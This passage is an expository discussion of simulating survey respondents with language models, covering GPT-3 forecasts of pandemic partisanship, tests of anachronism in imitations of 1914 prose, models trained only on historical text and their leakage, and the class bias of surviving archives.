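Every correction in the previous section needs answers from at least some members of the target population. Nobody can interview the Americans of 1860, and some living people, such as senior officials or members of very small minorities, rarely answer surveys. A language model will produce answers for all of them. Simulation is most attractive for these groups because there is often no survey to run instead, but that also makes it hardest to check. In the worked example, a population in which 60% agree and one in which 33% agree could lead to identical model answers. A researcher could tell which of the two she was studying from a few hundred interviews, but she can't interview members of a past society who have all died.

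Social scientists who study the past already rely on indirect evidence. The social psychologist Michael Varnum told Feltman in *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* that his field infers what people valued from records of marriage, divorce and crime, or from the words in old books. He would like to collect the same kind of data from ancient Romans or Vikings as he does from people today.

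### Validating in one place and simulating in another

Kozlowski and Evans propose extending the validate-then-simulate approach to cases like these. As Hullman and colleagues describe the proposal, researchers could use a model that has matched people's responses elsewhere for past and future attitudes, hard-to-reach groups, questionnaires too long for most people, and experiments that would put participants at risk. The case for this is that a model learns from all its text by the same procedure, so success on known questions is some reason to expect success on related ones. There may also be no other evidence available.

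Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Simulating Subjects*, list six weaknesses of current models, including uniformity and "atemporality", and warn that validation against human data remains essential. But a researcher studying a past society has to do that validation with data from other people.

A model's accuracy for surveyed populations may not carry over to populations without survey data. Surveys exist mainly for large, literate populations that are easy to reach, and those populations also leave a lot of text. Suppose a model's estimates are off by an average of 5 percentage points for ten well-surveyed countries, and by 25 points for a people with a hundredth as much text. Testing ten more well-surveyed countries would give a more precise estimate of the 5-point error but would not reveal the 25-point error.

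A researcher can check whether the model's error grows as she moves toward the period or group she wants to study. If a model is off by 4 points on surveys from 2020, 7 on surveys from 2000 and 12 on surveys from 1980, she has good reason not to trust it for 1900. A flat trend would be more encouraging, but the training text may include published results of the older surveys, which would make the past look easier to predict than it is.

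### Forecasting the politics of the pandemic

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text published up to October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) used this cutoff to study whether American liberals and conservatives split over masks, vaccines and lockdowns because of ideas they already held or because party leaders told them what to think.

Each prompt began by describing the speaker as either a conservative, lifelong Republican who voted for Trump or a liberal, lifelong Democrat who voted for Clinton. It then introduced the pandemic as one of the biggest political issues, with a lot of controversy over, for example, whether masks should be mandatory. It ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "I believe this is a", for GPT-3 to complete. The team wrote 179 wordings covering 49 issues, used each with both speakers and collected 500 completions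 per prompt, or 179,000 in total.

Each completion's score was how much closer its embedding was to "good idea" than to "bad idea" (or another similar pair of phrases). For each wording, a forecast counted as correct if the difference between the liberal and conservative scores had the same direction as the gap between the parties in surveys from 2020. GPT-3's forecasts were correct in 84% of cases.

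Guessing the direction at random would be right 50% of the time. Kozlowski and colleagues ran several statistical tests, including multilevel models, and GPT-3 beat chance in all of them (p < 0.001). But the issues are closely related. Anyone who correctly guessed that liberals would be more cautious would have been right about masks, vaccines and lockdowns together. If the 49 issues amounted to only five independent ones, random guessing would get at least four of them right 19% of the time.

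A simple rule is a tougher baseline than a coin flip. In 2019, an observer could have predicted that liberals would favour government protection and conservatives personal choice, as they did on gun control and motorcycle helmets. This rule correctly predicts that liberals would be keener on requiring proof of vaccination for flights and restaurants, which GPT-3 got wrong. But it wrongly predicts that liberals would be keener on banning visitors from countries with outbreaks, whereas GPT-3 correctly predicted that Republicans would be. If the rule matched GPT-3's overall score of about 84%, GPT-3 would have added little to it.

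But the rule may look obvious only in hindsight. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that a reasonable forecaster could have expected conservatives to demand the stricter measures.

The prompts also introduced some hindsight. The team chose the issues after the parties had divided over them, and the prompts described them as controversial. Terms such as "mandate" and "letting individuals choose" already had partisan associations in 2019, so GPT-3 may have responded to those associations more than to anything about a virus.

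The earliest surveys about the virus found relatively little difference between the parties, but a sizeable divide had grown by March 2020. Those first surveys are the closest we have to human answers from the population GPT-3 was supposed to represent, yet GPT-3's answers were more like later opinion. The study is therefore good evidence that the split was consistent with earlier political writing, some of it by party leaders and commentators, but weaker evidence that voters would have split the same way without their leaders' cues.

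The 84% also says nothing about size, since a simulated gap of 2 points counts as a match for a real gap of 40.

The study also provides a rare measurement of how much accuracy a model can lose between validation and simulation. The team first tested their prompts on 37 questions about established issues such as abortion and immigration. For 35 of them (95%), most wordings gave the right direction. On the pandemic, 84% of results were correct, so the error rate roughly tripled, although the two percentages count slightly different things. The pandemic simulation covered the same country a few months later, a setting far closer to the validation questions than ancient Rome would be.

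GPT-3 also wrongly predicted that conservatives would fear the virus more than liberals would. When asked for reasons, its simulated conservatives often described the virus as a foreign biological weapon, while its simulated liberals trusted government and scientists to cope. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such errors may show where history departed from what earlier discourse suggested would happen. That is possible, but a model that had learned conservatism badly would make the same errors. Forecasts can't test the method if every wrong one is explained as a surprise in history.

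### Asking a modern model to write as if it were 1914

A researcher interested in 1914 can't use the GPT-3 method with a current model, because that model has learned from a century of later text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested three remedies: prompting a modern model with period examples, fine-tuning it on period text, and pretraining a new model only on period text.

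For the prompting test, the researchers gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, stated the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. For the pretraining test, they trained GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million parameters, on books published between 1880 and 1914. They then dated all the continuations with a separate program, which they had trained on American texts from 1810–2009 to estimate publication dates. The table shows how far the estimated dates were from those for real period prose, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 if the two sets of dates are identical).

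| Method | Divergence from real prose |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, 20 examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages | 0.002 |

A program that estimates when text was written most often dated GPT-4o's prose to the twenty-first century, and extra examples didn't help. Fine-tuning seems to solve the problem, but the program probably relied on coarse features of style, so it could miss ideas from 2025 in prose that sounds like 1914.

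The team therefore turned to human readers and to subjects that people now understand differently. One passage described Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another discussed beri-beri, a nutritional disease that writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. A third, from 1913, described a colourful sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of a world without an atmosphere.

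Three experts judged whether each model's answers were plausible for 1914. They accepted 48% of GPT-4o mini's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of those from a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. They found the task hard, partly because it was difficult to decide how ethnocentric an answer had to be to count as plausible. They often had to look things up, and they agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect).

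The result was clearer on an easier task, in which new experts saw four answers to the same question, three from models and one from a real period source, and had to pick the real one.

| Source | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% |

Readers could distinguish the fine-tuned model's imitation from real period prose, but not reliably. They chose the real passage 56% of the time. If the imitation had been perfect, they would have chosen the real passage and the imitation equally often, about 43% of the time each.

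Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pretraining on period text. Their caution is justified because the readers never judged GPT-1914, whose prose was less coherent than GPT-4o's. The main argument for pretraining is that a model can't reproduce ideas from text it was never trained on. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o and may now imitate the period better. But no prompt can fully remove what a model has learned about later events, as Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs*, and better imitation could make the remaining anachronisms harder to notice.

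### Models trained only on old text

In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed building language models trained on historical text for use in psychology. They called these historical large language models, according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*. Varnum told Feltman that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet given one a modern survey or experiment.

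By late 2026, researchers had released many language models trained on historical text. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained the 13-billion-parameter model Talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese.

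Keeping later text out of a historical corpus is difficult. Talkie's developers filtered its corpus for anachronisms, but the model still has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one source of leakage in TypewriterLM to library catalogues, which may date a journal by its first issue. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass as text from before 1913, and TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Old texts can also contain later additions. *Lüshi-1840* notes that the developer of a model based on Chinese texts from before 1424 found eighteenth-century editing in 19% of the documents.

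To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues asked models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The table shows the percentage of events for which each model gave correct information that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Cut-off | Events before the cut-off | Events after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, chat version | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
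| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The last column is weaker evidence against leakage than it looks. TimeCapsuleLLM passes because it recalls almost nothing from any period. TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the events before its cut-off, so it would probably also miss most of the later events that had leaked into its corpus. If it recalled leaked events as well as earlier ones, leaked text would cover about 0.6% ÷ 0.203 = 3% of the later events. The true share could be higher, since an event mentioned in one misdated journal is harder to learn than one mentioned in a thousand books.

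A second test needs no questions. A model's surprise at a description of an event is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) ÷ length in bytes

For models with a historical cut-off, average surprise at events rose around the cut-off date and stayed higher afterwards. Surprise stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model, so the rise doesn't simply come from later events being harder to predict. Neither test can detect modern values that leaked into the training data. A few modern introductions to old novels could change a model's answers about marriage without teaching it about any later events, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such leakage is hard to find.

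Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Talkie's developers first fine-tuned it on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other old reference books. They then used Claude, a modern model, to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. Levine and colleagues say this inevitably made Talkie's behaviour more modern, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made up of words from a historical passage and a short list of function words. This keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, although Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples.

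### The year a model answers from

Most of a historical model's training text may be much older than its cut-off. Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested Talkie before its release, reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that he asked it "what year is it?" 100 times and got a median answer of around 1860. When asked who was president of the United States, Talkie might name Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, or James Buchanan, who left it in 1861.

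Breen suspects that post-training caused the distortion. One of the etiquette manuals dates from 1859, and he thinks the base model is well informed about the 1920s. The 100 answers alone aren't enough to tell whether he is right, but asking the base model to continue a newspaper page with a date on it would help.

Training on texts from different dates can seriously mislead someone using a model to study a culture. Suppose 10% of writers supported votes for women in 1860 and 60% did in 1930. If 70% of a model's answers follow the older texts and 30% the newer ones, it will show 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25% support, which is wrong for both years. Stating the year in the prompt should help, and Breen found that prompts with a more modern tone drew answers from the later part of Talkie's date range. Training on a single decade would reduce the mixing but leave much less text to learn from.

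### Checks that remain possible

A researcher can test a model on surveys taken after its training text ended. Regular national polls began in the United States in the mid-1930s, so Talkie's developers could ask it the questions from those early polls and compare its answers with the respondents'. They would need to leave out questions on Roosevelt's policies, because some text about those policies leaked into the training data. For recent decades, ChronoGPT has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, which would allow many such tests. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend training more models in chronological order and releasing a version for each period. A good result would support using the model for the years just before the polls began, in the same country, but would be much weaker evidence about its accuracy for 1800. Some of any mismatch would come from real changes in opinion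 between the cut-off and the survey.

**Held-out documents.** Societies before the twentieth century left no surveys, but they left petitions, diaries, letters and records of votes. A developer can keep some of these out of a model's training data and test how well the model predicts them. If it predicts mill workers' letters far less accurately than clergymen's, it has probably learned little about how mill workers wrote. Unusual spelling could also cause the difference, so the developer should test a modern model on the same letters as a control. The developer also has to remove reprints and quotations of the held-out documents from the training data, or the model can score well from memory.

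TypewriterLM learned mostly from one university's library books, while Talkie's corpus also includes newspapers, patents and court decisions. If the two models give opposite answers about divorce, at least one answer depends on the choice of archive. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both collections may contain the same books. Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" of Talkie, which has the same design but was trained on web pages. Any difference between the twins' base versions must come from the text, but that includes scanning errors as well as culture. In their experiments, uncorrected machine transcriptions of old books were only 30% as useful for training as human transcriptions.

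Historians can spot an invented institution or an argument nobody made at the time. Underwood's experts had difficulty judging plausibility, so it may work better to mix real and simulated answers, unlabelled, and ask historians to tell them apart. A simulated answer that passes as real could have come from the period, but the test doesn't show how many people would have given it. Historians also learned about the period largely from the surviving documents, so they may not notice errors about things those documents leave out.

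Members of a living group can check a model's answers, and their judgement is especially valuable because models tend to describe a group as outsiders see it. Even 30 members of a small religious community could say which answers they recognise, and their own answers would start to provide the missing human data. It is worth trying hard to find such people before treating a group as unreachable.

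### Who got into print

Even a model with no leakage and a precise date would mostly reflect people who published. When Breen asked Talkie 70 times about its profession, age and home, the answers overwhelmingly described men, surprisingly often from London, with professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman.

Living people differ in how much they write, and texts from the past have also gone through further selection. Varnum notes that for most of history few people could read and write. A publisher then had to accept a text, a library had to keep it, and someone had to scan it. Göttlich and colleagues cite Ahmad's argument that the unequal survival and digitisation of texts, and the dominance of some languages, can carry colonial hierarchies into models trained on historical texts. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of the text in TypewriterLM's corpus, while the records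 of the Old Bailey, a London criminal court which recorded poor people's testimony, make up 0.07%.

Varnum suggests using what psychologists know about social class today to adjust a model's answers for class, and then comparing the results with other historical records. This adjustment assumes that class affected people's thinking in the past as it does now, which is something a historian would want to find out.

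Reweighting by class also requires representative text from the classes that wrote little. Suppose that in 1880 the class that published was 10% of a population and 80% of it supported some measure, compared with 30% of everyone else. True support was 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 = 35%. If the publishing class wrote 98% of the archive and the other 2% came from unusually educated workers, 60% of whom supported the measure, the archive would show about 80% support. Weighting each class by its share of the population lowers the estimate to 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62%, which is still 27 points too high.

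Asking Talkie to answer as a mill worker doesn't avoid this problem, because the answer will draw heavily on what novelists, reformers and employers wrote about mill workers. Breen proposes using court testimony, wills, parish records and account books to build simulations of ordinary people. These sources reach further down the social scale, but a clerk usually chose what to record, and a witness in court had reasons to mention some things and leave out others. For people who left no words, a bigger archive can only add more of what their literate neighbours wrote about them.
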